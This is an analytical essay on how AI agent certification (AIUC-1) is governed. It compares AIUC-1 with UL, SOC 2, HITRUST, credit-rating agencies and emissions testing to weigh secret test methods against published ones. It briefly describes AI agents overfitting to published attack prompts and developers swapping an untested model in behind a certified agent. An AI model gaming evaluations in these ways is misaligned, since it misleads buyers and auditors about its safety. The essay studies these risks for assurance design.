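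Claims can discipline AIUC only for agents that it insures. ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, announced the first policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. Dattani expects nearly every valuable use of AI to need independent testing, but only some to need insurance. If an agent has a certificate but no policy, AIUC faces no claims when it fails. Some harm never becomes a claim either, as when a hiring agent unfairly rejects applicants who never learn why. The founders' reply is reasonable for insured agents whose failures cause obvious financial losses, but much weaker for other agents.

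### How ISO and ForHumanity divide the work

Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organizations hold the roles that AIUC combines. ISO and the IEC publish the requirements but do not certify anyone. Competing certifiers audit companies and issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Sensiba reports that the ANSI National Accreditation Board granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025.

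The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the certifier first reviews the documents and design of the company's management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years. The company still pays its certifier, but a certifier that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation.

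This separation does not make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate better evidence about a particular agent, since a well-managed company can still sell an agent that leaks data. AIUC-1 addresses the agent itself, which many buyers care about more, but the assessment comes from a less independent source. Zeltser recommends checking for both certificates.

ForHumanity, a nonprofit, uses copyright to control its audit criteria. Its *Authored work acceptable use standards* describes the criteria as the work of volunteers around the world, who gave ForHumanity their share of the intellectual property. ForHumanity's board votes on the audit standards every quarter. The terms reserve all rights but also refer to a Creative Commons license that requires attribution and forbids commercial use and altered versions. They include separate provisions for companies that have passed an audit, firms that sell audits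 and firms that help others prepare.

Because altered versions are banned, two auditors who claim to apply the criteria should be applying the same text. The ban also stops a critic from publishing a corrected edition. Under *Baker v. Selden*, though, an American auditor could probably still use the underlying method by another name.

ForHumanity also lets licensees use its material in connection with publications and conferences only if the use "reflects favorably" on the work and on ForHumanity. The law often allows critics to quote a text without a license, but an auditor that depends on a license may prefer to keep its doubts private. A nonprofit owner has no investors demanding a return, but it can still want to protect its brand.

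| Role | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ForHumanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the criteria | AIUC, with outside advisers | ISO and IEC committees | ForHumanity's board |
| Approves auditors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies | ForHumanity, through licenses |
| Examines the company | An accredited auditor, with technical tests by AIUC | The certifier | A third-party auditor |
| Decides who passes | AIUC | The certifier | A third-party auditor |

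### Choosing a certifier who is just strict enough

Even when the roles are separate, the company being examined can still choose its certifier. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analyzed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a sponsor promotes an idea or product to users who cannot judge its quality. Certifiers can judge it, but those that care more about the sponsor's profits approve weaker products. Users know how lenient each certifier is, so the sponsor picks the most lenient one whose approval will still persuade them.

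Suppose an agent's value to a buyer, after its price, is equally likely to fall anywhere between a loss of $300,000 and a gain of $100,000. The average is a loss of $100,000, so nobody buys an uncertified agent. A strict certifier approves only agents that benefit the buyer, which is a quarter of them. A more lenient certifier also approves agents that lose the buyer up to $100,000, so half of all agents pass. Those agents are worth zero on average, just enough for buyers to accept them. The developer chooses the lenient certifier because it doubles the chance of approval. Buyers then gain nothing on average, whereas an agent approved by the strict certifier would have gained them an average of $50,000.

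A developer can make concessions instead of using a stricter certifier. If the developer cuts its price by $50,000, it can use a certifier lenient enough to approve three quarters of agents, and buyers will still break even. A developer with an excellent reputation may not need a certificate. Lerner and Tirole later studied real standard-setting organizations with Benjamin Chiao and found that those friendlier to sponsors asked them for fewer concessions, as the model predicts.

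AI assurance may work less well than the model predicts in one respect, because buyers often do not know how strict a certifier is. A developer can then choose a more lenient certifier than informed buyers would accept. Published criteria help, but buyers also need failure rates and some evidence of how agents perform after certification.

The model also applies to AIUC, which has to persuade buyers that its standard is worth using. Schellman's and the AICPA's names give AIUC-1 credibility that a young startup would need years to build. The model implies that AIUC should seek only as much outside scrutiny as buyers demand. If large customers insisted on an outside accreditor for AIUC-1's auditors, AIUC would have a commercial reason to accept one.

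### Who else would write the standard

AIUC's defenders can fairly question whether anyone else would have written an agent standard. Investors paid for the early work. Goldman reported $15 million at the launch, and Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, put the amount raised at $40 million by September 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does not test agents, which have changed greatly since then. A committee that took three years to write each edition would miss many of buyers' concerns.

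An organization can fund the writing of a standard without also taking on other roles, such as certification. Suppose a drafting team costs $1.5 million a year. If independent certifiers issued 150 certificates a year, a levy of $10,000 on each would pay for the team. With only 20 certificates, the levy would be $75,000, which might exceed the price of a small certification. Combining the roles is therefore easier to justify when a standard is new than when it is widely used. But by the time levies could cover the cost, the owner has more income to lose from separating the roles, so buyers and partners such as the AICPA have the most influence before they commit themselves.

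Slow committees are less of a problem than they seem, because some parts of a method go out of date faster than others. A requirement to test an agent against current attacks and report the failures could last for years, while the attacks might need replacing every month. A formal body could set the requirement and let testing firms, which move faster, choose the attacks. Some requirements also go out of date quickly, as AIUC's new rules for voice agents show, and revising those quarterly is an advantage.

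Competition may eventually limit what AIUC can charge. Mindgard expects rival standards for agents and considers NIST, the US government's standards institute, the most likely source. A free standard from NIST would influence federal agencies. But if thousands of companies had already organized their evidence to fit AIUC-1, a better standard might come too late to replace it.

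## Who owned the standards in earlier certification markets

Through most of the twentieth century, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) wrote safety standards for American electrical products, tested products against them and decided which ones passed, as AIUC now does for AI. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded UL in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which devices were likely to burn down the buildings they covered. Those insurers paid the claims when a device started a fire, so they had a stronger reason to want strict tests than AIUC, which earns a commission on policies.

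Manufacturers later paid UL to test their products, and products that passed could carry its label. UL sold copies of its standards, so a rival laboratory could read them. Until the late 1980s, though, federal rules on workplace equipment gave a rival's approval little value.

### The rule that named two laboratories

In 1970, Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate workplace safety. Several of OSHA's rules required an outside laboratory to approve equipment such as scaffold hoists and fire extinguishers. Some rules accepted approval only from UL or Factory Mutual, a laboratory owned by insurers of industrial property. Others accepted approval from any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and gave those two as examples, but OSHA did not define the term or give other laboratories a way to qualify.

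MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, spent about 15 years trying to qualify. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an account sympathetic to MET's founder, Leonard Frier, describes the delays. OSHA issued an approval procedure in 1973 but never used it. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice about the lack of competition. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled by promising a new rule by March 1984. OSHA conceded in an analysis that it had in effect sponsored a duopoly, then missed the deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge gave the agency 120 days.

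In the resulting rule, printed in the Federal Register (1988) that April, OSHA deleted the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions. Any laboratory could now apply for recognition. To be recognized, it had to show that it had the staff and equipment for the products it wanted to test, would inspect factories and check how manufacturers used its label, was independent of manufacturers and of the employers who had to buy approved equipment, and handled complaints fairly. UL did not resist the change, and its representative told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named." The only objection on record came from a contractors' association, which thought that unfamiliar labels would confuse the public.

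OSHA opened testing to UL's competitors, but a footnote to its rule left the references to UL's standards unchanged. A recognized laboratory could test against a standard that somebody else had written, as long as the standard was generally accepted as safe, kept up to date and open to comment from a range of interests. UL's competitors therefore became customers for its standards. By early 1990, one of them, MET, had asked OSHA to extend its recognition to two UL standards.

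Publishing the standards would have achieved much less than removing the two laboratories' names from OSHA's rules. If OSHA had put every UL standard in public libraries but kept the names, MET could have read all the requirements but still could not have sold an approval that an employer could rely on.

### How UL stayed ahead

The new rule favored UL and Factory Mutual, which OSHA recognized automatically for five years while every other laboratory had to undergo a review. MET's recognition covered a few dozen named standards. When one of them changed, MET had to ask OSHA for permission to use the new version, which could take months or years, while UL could switch at once. Courts had held in several cases that manufacturers had a duty to follow the latest standard, so MET had reason to fear that its customers would go back to UL.

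In 1993 OSHA extended the incumbents' temporary status indefinitely, and MET sued for a third time. The court ordered OSHA to finish its review of UL and Factory Mutual. OSHA's lead auditor had already reported that some UL programs, which handed part of the testing to manufacturers, appeared to go beyond OSHA's rules. In March 1995 the agency reinterpreted those rules to fit what UL was doing.

By then more than ten laboratories could certify at least some products. Compliance Engineering Magazine reported lower costs and much shorter waits, though it gave no figures. UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90% for components. Seven years after the rule, the threat of competition had helped buyers more than it had increased rivals' sales. UL has since split its activities between a nonprofit that publishes the standards and a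 company, UL Solutions, that sells the testing.

### SOC 2 and the accountants' license

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) came to own a security framework almost by accident. In 1992 it issued SAS 70, an auditing standard. If a company used an outside firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor needed to know whether that firm's records were reliable. SAS 70 set out how a second auditor could examine the payroll firm and report on it. The payroll firm chose its own control objectives, so two SAS 70 reports could cover quite different things.

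As companies moved their data to outside computing services, providers began to advertise SAS 70 reports as proof of good security, which the standard was never meant to provide. Around 2011 the AICPA replaced it with several kinds of report. SOC 1 kept the original purpose. For SOC 2, the AICPA wrote criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditors' professional body therefore took over setting the criteria from the company under examination, although each company still designs its own controls.

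The AICPA publishes the criteria and sells a detailed guide to applying them. Only an independent firm of certified public accountants may issue a SOC 2 report, and the company being examined chooses and pays that firm. Skilled security engineers without an accountant's license could examine the same company against the same criteria, because copyright does not protect methods, as *Baker v. Selden* established. But they could not call the result a SOC 2 report, and customers who ask for one would probably not accept it.

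The license restricts who signs the report, but software now does much of the preparation by collecting evidence and checking it against the criteria. Ostendio (2022), which sells such software, announced that it was the first company to take a new AICPA license for platforms. It said demand for SOC 2 work had risen by almost 50%, and that competitors offering "quick, cheap, automated" audits had lowered the value of the reports. The platform license forbids software firms from making misleading statements about how long an audit will take or what it will cost, because the accountant has to decide both.

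The incentive Ostendio described is real, although Ostendio had an obvious interest in making unlicensed competitors look careless. A company that needs a report to close a sale wants it soon, and the software seller can recommend an accountant who works fast. The AICPA can use its ownership of the content to control what licensees advertise. But it has to rely on professional discipline to stop an accountant from signing too quickly, and it would have that power even if nobody owned the criteria.

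Other professional bodies sell similar permissions. The IIA, which represents internal auditors, offers one-year licenses that let software firms build its standards into their products. Licensees may not put the text into a generative AI platform without written authorization. With such terms, an owner can decide which AI tools check evidence against its standard, and so influence how auditors work as well as what they look for.

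The AICPA's proposed revision of the SOC 2 criteria would bring AI into the framework. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data, training data and automated decisions. Points of focus are matters for the auditor to consider, so a company would not have to satisfy each one separately. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, with earlier use allowed. That date is 14 months after the draft appeared, long enough for AIUC to revise AIUC-1 four times. Meanwhile, the AICPA is piloting its joint offering with AIUC.

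### HITRUST

HITRUST, founded in 2007 to serve American healthcare, kept more control than either UL or the AICPA. It wrote a security framework that combines requirements from several laws and standards. Companies can obtain the text under a license. The company being assessed pays an outside firm approved by HITRUST to carry out the assessment. HITRUST then reviews the firm's work and issues the certificate itself.

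HITRUST also licenses firms that help others prepare for assessment, and it sells the software used for assessments. When Ostendio became a licensee for preparation work, its clients used HITRUST's platform alongside Ostendio's own. The owner of a standard can therefore earn money at several stages without doing the assessment.

HITRUST's central review is an advantage over SOC 2, in which the accountant's signature is final, because HITRUST sees the work of all its assessors and can send back a careless report. But a company that finds HITRUST too expensive, too slow or too strict cannot get the same certificate elsewhere, and has to persuade its own clients to accept a different framework. No court or agency has made HITRUST share control over its certification, partly because its position depends on what hospitals and insurers ask for, whereas MET could sue because a government rule had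 shut it out.

| | UL's standards after 1988 | SOC 2 | HITRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | UL | AICPA | HITRUST |
| Can read them | Anyone who buys a copy | Anyone | Licensees |
| Can test against them | Laboratories that OSHA recognizes | Independent accounting firms | Assessors that HITRUST approves |
| Issues the result | The laboratory | The accounting firm | HITRUST |
| Pays the tester | The manufacturer | The company under examination | The company under examination |

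Of the three, HITRUST most resembles AIUC-1. The main difference is that AIUC runs the technical tests as well.

### When a private standard becomes law

Legislators often cite a private standard instead of writing their own technical rules. A building code, for example, may require fire doors to meet a named standard without reprinting it. People must then obey a text that a private body owns and may charge them to read. In *Statement of Jim Pauley*, Pauley (2026), who heads the National Fire Protection Association, publisher of the main American electrical code, counts more than 23,000 references to such standards in US federal regulations alone.

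Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, posted many of these standards without permission. The NFPA sued, along with a society of heating engineers and ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that when the nonprofit posted standards that governments had incorporated into law, it was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

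In April 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, extended the argument to a business. UpCodes runs a website where anyone with an account can read building codes, and it charges for extras such as annotation and AI tools. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026), the dispute concerned ten ASTM standards that form part of the 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places had adopted as law. The court thought UpCodes was likely to win. ASTM wrote the standards to improve industry practice, whereas UpCodes copied them to tell people what the law required. Copying whole documents was reasonable because the code had incorporated them in full.

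The ruling is provisional because the court only had to decide whether to stop UpCodes while the case continued. It left many questions about ASTM's losses for later. It also did not cancel ASTM's copyright, which still protects standards that no law has adopted.

Congress has been considering a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standards body keep its copyright in a standard cited in law if everyone could read the text online for free. Standards bodies are divided over the bill. The NFPA, which already lets people read its standards for free, supports it. *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* (2026) opposes it on behalf of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes standards for boilers, cranes and nuclear plants. Delli Venneri points out that a local official could force ASME to publish a standard for free by citing it, and that ASME cannot refuse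 the citation.

Even if the bill passed, it might not achieve much. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, support it but note that it leaves the fair use defense intact. A company like UpCodes could therefore accept that ASTM's copyright is valid and still win. Supporters have introduced the bill in several Congresses without success (IPWatchdog, *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards*, 2026), and in April 2026 it had reached a House subcommittee hearing.

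In the European Union, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the EU rules the standard covers. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, and the Commission refused. The EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the court reasoned that the standards had become part of EU law, so people should have free access to them.

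CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, read the ruling more narrowly. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), they accepted that the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosure, but maintained that the copyright survived. That is correct as far as it goes, because the Court annulled a refusal to disclose documents and did not rule that anyone may republish them. By May 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) supported letting people read harmonised standards for free, provided the two bodies kept their copyright.

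The Commission has since begun to rewrite the underlying law. One of its officials told a March 2026 hearing of the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, that the revision should carry out the Court's rulings and that standards should be "public, free, and accessible." The Commission published its proposal in October. It also wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and to let organizations outside the official bodies contribute. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small firms are already asking for more influence than the proposal gives them.

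People who can read a finished standard for free still may not know which company proposed a given requirement or what the drafting committee rejected. CEN and CENELEC are developing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that this work becomes more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

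### Whether free access cost the standards bodies money

Standards bodies argue that anyone who gives away the text of a standard takes the income that pays for the next edition. Writing standards costs money even with unpaid experts on the committees, and sales and licenses cover that cost. Pauley describes more than 250 NFPA committees, hundreds of multi-day meetings a year and a paid technical staff. He argues that other sources of funding would be worse. If industry paid directly, the companies with the most at stake would fund the rules they have to follow, and if government paid, taxpayers would have to support a large bureaucracy.

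The NFPA depends on selling its standards because, by Pauley's account, it takes no money from the industries they affect and does not rely on government funding to write them. Yet it lets anyone read the incorporated standards online for free. Electricians and builders evidently still buy copies they can keep and use at work, which cost less than $170 each. A publisher can therefore offer free reading and still earn income from sales, at least for a code that a whole trade uses daily. The NFPA fears that other companies will offer equally convenient copies.

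In the D.C. Circuit case, the court noted that the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis of their losses, although Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about fifteen years. ASTM's sales had risen over that period. The NFPA's had recently fallen, but they rise and fall as new editions come out. This is weak evidence that the free copies did no harm, since ASTM might have sold still more without them, and a nonprofit's scanned documents are a poorer substitute for purchased standards than a well-designed commercial website would be.

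The Third Circuit needed to know what share of ASTM's revenue came from standards that are part of the law, but it did not have that figure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a body earns 70% of its income from sales, 40% of those sales are of standards cited in law, and 25% of the buyers of cited standards switch to a free copy. It loses 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 7% of its income, which would hurt but probably not close it. If 90% of its sales are of cited standards and 50% of those buyers switch, it loses almost a third of its income. The standards bodies would have to disclose the real figures to make their case.

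Free access may reduce ASME's sales more than the NFPA's. ASME sells detailed engineering documents to a smaller group of manufacturers, and a manufacturer that only needs to look up a few measurements may be content with a free page. It is too early to measure the effect in Europe, but *Is it really all about the money* confirms that standards bodies there rely on sales to fund their work.

### What is different about AI

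A laboratory that bought UL's standard for an extension cord could build the test equipment from the text, buy the cord in a shop and repeat UL's test. AIUC-1 gives an AI tester the requirements but not the attack scenarios, and the tester also needs the developer's permission to test anything beyond the public product. Opening the right to test to other firms would therefore take more in AI than it did in 1988. A regulator would have to make the standard's owner share its scenarios with approved rivals, or accept different scenarios as equivalent if they find similar faults in the same agents.

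Publishing a test method in full was also safer for electrical products than it is for AI agents. A manufacturer that designs its cord to pass a published heat test has made a cooler cord, but an agent trained on known attack prompts may resist only those prompts. The argument for free access to the law therefore applies to the criteria a company must meet. It is much weaker for held-out test items, because a company can obey the law without seeing them.

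The largest difference between AI and these earlier markets is speed. The NFPA usually takes two or more years to write or revise a standard and repeats the process every three to five years. That suits wiring, which changes slowly. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI's score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 70.3%. A test written for the July model could have become too easy for the November model while a committee was still collecting comments on it.

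OSHA's way of approving laboratories is also unsuitable because AI standards change so quickly. MET could wait months for permission to use a revised standard. If an AI tester needed such permission for every quarterly revision of AIUC-1, it might never be allowed to use the current version, and AIUC would have the same advantage UL had. A regulator could avoid this by approving a tester for a type of work, such as attacking agents that handle payments, and letting it adopt new editions immediately. OSHA recognized that testing novel products, which it called "experimental," takes different skills from routine testing, and most AI testing is experimental in this sense.

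The product can change after the test, too. OSHA required laboratories to inspect factories to make sure that later cords matched the one they had tested. An AI developer can change the model behind a certified agent overnight, for every customer at once. AIUC's quarterly tests partly address this, but an agent could still run on an untested model for most of a quarter.

Fast revision weakens the argument that free access cuts a standards owner's income. Federal regulations generally adopt one edition of a standard, and later editions do not become law automatically. By the time the UpCodes case reached the Third Circuit, ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, and the court doubted that free copies of the old editions hurt sales of the new ones much. The owner of an AI standard that changes every quarter would lose even fewer sales, because the edition in the law would soon be out of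 date and buyers would want the current one. However, companies bound by that law might have to satisfy an old edition for the regulator and a new one for their customers.

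## How secret and published methods performed in earlier markets

AI testers who keep their methods secret often argue that developers would game published ones. Critics reply that a secret method can get worse without anyone noticing. Credit ratings, car emissions, security software and factory pollution provide evidence on both claims, although nobody in these markets ran an experiment that changed only how much of a method was public.

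### Bonds designed to pass a published model

Critics have compared AIUC to credit rating agencies, which grade debt from AAA (safest) to D (in default). Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies rated many collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The issuer of a CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average asset in the pool.

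To rate the top tranche, an agency simulated the pool's losses thousands of times and looked for a level they would almost never exceed. For a seven-year AAA tranche, Fitch allowed at most a 0.08% chance that losses would exceed that level. If the chance of losing more than 30% of the pool was 0.08% or less, the top 70% could be rated AAA.

Issuers could do the same calculation. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that Moody's published its CDO method on its website for anyone to use (Witt (2010), *Statement of Gary Witt*). According to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the banks that designed CDOs also had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely ratings before asking for them. If a tranche failed the software's test for a AAA rating, the designer could shrink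 it or change the assets and run the software again. In the paper's example, a tranche that must withstand a 30% loss withstands 30.72%.

A designer who knows a model can exploit what it leaves out. Witt said that the most important inputs to Moody's CDO model were the assets' existing ratings. Suppose two bonds are both rated BBB, but one pays 6% interest and the other 7% because investors consider it riskier. If the model uses only the rating, it assigns both bonds the same risk. An issuer who knows this can fill the pool with 7% bonds and still get the AAA rating.

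Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. On average, 75.5% of each CDO was rated AAA, although the average asset in the pools was rated BB+, below investment grade. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings remained. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) describes many of these products as engineered to obtain high ratings. It attributes 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to CDOs backed by other securities, many of them based on mortgages.

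These figures do not separate gaming from honest error. Witt said that Moody's, like almost every other large market participant, had failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble. A secret model with the same assumptions about house prices would also have produced ratings that were too high. It might not have stayed secret for long, because the banks brought the agencies one deal after another and could learn from each response.

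Witt accepted that issuers will design their deals around a method they know. He still thought publication was worthwhile because it disciplined the agency, invited suggestions and made it likely that outsiders would catch any departure from the method. He had helped manage the group that used the method, so he had some reason to defend it.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

The Volkswagen case is stronger evidence that a company can exploit a known test. Regulators measured a car's emissions indoors by running it on rollers through a sequence of speeds set out in public rules. The rules had to be public so that manufacturers could design their cars to meet the limits and check them before submission.

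Volkswagen equipped its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

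Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them in ordinary traffic, and published their results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. Three cars is a tiny sample, but such large excesses were unlikely to be due to chance, and California's regulator confirmed the problem with its own tests. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults. In September 2015, after the EPA had threatened not to approve its next year's models, it admitted to the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

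To cheat in this way, Volkswagen needed to know the test in advance and recognize when it was happening. The researchers made recognition impossible by testing on the road. They still relied on the public emissions limit, because without it they would have had little basis for judging their readings.

The European Union later added a road test for new models, starting in September 2017. Its rules specify the mix of city, country and motorway driving, but the traffic and exact route vary, so a manufacturer that knows all the rules still can't program a car for one particular trip.

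### Adjustments outside the published model

Witt expected outsiders to notice if an agency departed from its published method. The published version of the CDO study, Griffin and Tang (2012), found frequent departures at one of the three main agencies, which it does not name. For each of the 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang compared the AAA share that the agency's model supported with the share the agency approved.

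The researchers first checked that the agency's model was conventional. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation they built, but the AAA shares that the agency approved had a correlation of only 0.49 with its own model's results. The 2009 draft reports that the agency raised the AAA share above the model's result in 84% of cases, and that the average change was 12.1 percentage points in the issuer's favor. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the least AAA debt, it allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model already allowed about 85%, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different risks had similar AAA shares.

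Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by the manager's experience or by features such as insurance and credit lines, which could be good reasons for an agency to depart from its model. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had been adding useful information.

They also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's AA standard for default risk. With both problems taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three letter grades lower. The draft estimated that the difference was worth about $86 billion across the sample.

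The agencies' replies were general, and most came before the study. Fitch had written in 2006 that its ratings came from a committee and were "not simply model output," and Moody's made a similar point in 2009. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. He also said virtually no one had anticipated the collapse. An unexpected crash could explain why so many ratings failed at once, but not why they had differed from the model when the agency issued them.

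Few outsiders could have noticed the adjustments at the time, because issuers sold CDOs privately and information about the assets in each pool was hard to get. Griffin and Tang could measure the adjustments because they had both the agency's data on each deal and the model's results. To let outsiders check its judgment, an agency would have had to publish the model's result next to each rating and explain any difference.

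*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a later draft by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), examined S&P and Moody's together and found that both had gone beyond their models in a way consistent with competitive pressure. Witt, who saw that pressure from the inside, said issuers could change agencies at any time and were willing to threaten to do so to get their way.

### Competition among raters

More competition could make ratings worse if issuers can leave a strict agency for a lenient one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare those industries.

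Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

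Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that default was not inherently harder to predict there. Their explanation for why ratings predicted default less well in those industries is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects competitors to take some of its future profits.

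Later studies disagree about how general the result is. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same market with more attention to unobserved differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, and found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another competitor, gained share. The effect of competition may therefore depend on the competitor.

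This research is relevant because rating quality may have fallen for years in a market where every rating was public. Investors could see the grades but had to wait for defaults to learn whether the grades still meant the same thing. None of the research tests secrecy directly, since the agencies' methods did not become more secret where Fitch grew.

### A monopoly certifier that reveals very little

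Competition can also make certifiers more informative. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a certifier that can discover a product's quality and chooses how much to tell buyers. The certifier announces its fee and disclosure rule in advance and never lies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. Each seller knows its product's value, but buyers do not, so they pay what they expect it to be worth. A monopoly certifier charges $49 and gives every product the same certificate. If buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, every seller pays for one. Certified products then sell for their average value, $50, so each seller keeps $1, the certifier takes $49, and buyers learn nothing about quality.

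If the certifier revealed each product's exact value, it would earn an average of $12.50 per seller instead of $49. Its best fee would be $25, which only sellers of products worth more than $50 would pay. The rest would sell uncertified products for $25, their average value. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would earn more by turning those away, but buyers would learn from a certificate only that the product was not harmful.

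Buyers in Lizzeri's model know exactly what the certificate means, so publishing the criteria would not give them more information, though publishing scores would. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because a seller with an excellent product prefers a certifier that will say so. This is compatible with Becker and Milbourn's work because Lizzeri's certifiers always follow the rule they announced, whereas a rating agency can quietly relax its standards. Competition in his model affects how much a certifier discloses, while Becker and Milbourn are concerned with the accuracy of what is disclosed.

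### NSS Labs and the vendors it tested

NSS Labs compared competing security software products in public tests and sold the reports. It also tested single products privately for the companies that made them. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to privately test Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. CrowdStrike considered the testing inaccurate and refused to take part in a public comparison, but NSS Labs included Falcon anyway.

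CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in February 2017, days before NSS Labs was due to present its test results at a large security conference. CrowdStrike said the testing was incomplete and that NSS Labs had obtained the software illegally. CrowdStrike's Falcon was one of only two products to receive the lowest rating, "Caution," according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results*.

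The US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report. In the court's *Memorandum*, the judge explained that NSS Labs had used "black box" testing, which measures how well a product stops attacks without examining how it works. He had read the report and found no trade secrets in it. He also thought that NSS Labs' business would be in danger if vendors could stop publication whenever they disliked a method. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them in public, and customers would learn how far to trust the tester.

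The judge described the data as "likely true," but NSS Labs retracted the results in May 2019 as part of a confidential settlement (Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019)). TechTarget reports that NSS Labs admitted the results were incomplete and apologized. NSS Labs also said in its statement that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features turned on. Like OpenAI's low first score on ARC-AGI-3, the bad result came at least partly from the test setup. The correction took more than two years, and by then customers were choosing between newer products.

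CrowdStrike alleged that NSS Labs got the software by paying a consultant to find a client who would order a trial license and hand over the login details. NSS Labs answered that nothing in the order was false. Another judge let the fraud claim proceed in the US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), because a statement can be literally true and still deceive. The parties settled before any court ruled on whether the allegation was true.

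Meanwhile NSS Labs had sued the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body in which vendors outnumber testers. In May 2018 AMTSO had adopted a standard that required testers to give vendors a test plan in advance but did not prescribe a test method. NSS Labs argued that vendors could use the plan to prepare their products, and that vendors had agreed to boycott any tester that did not follow the standard. AMTSO wrote that "opaque or unfair" procedures waste vendors' money and distract them from finding real threats, and that tests are fairer when testers and vendors discuss the product and the method.

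In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that a body made up mainly of vendors qualified for the legal protection Congress had given to standards organizations.

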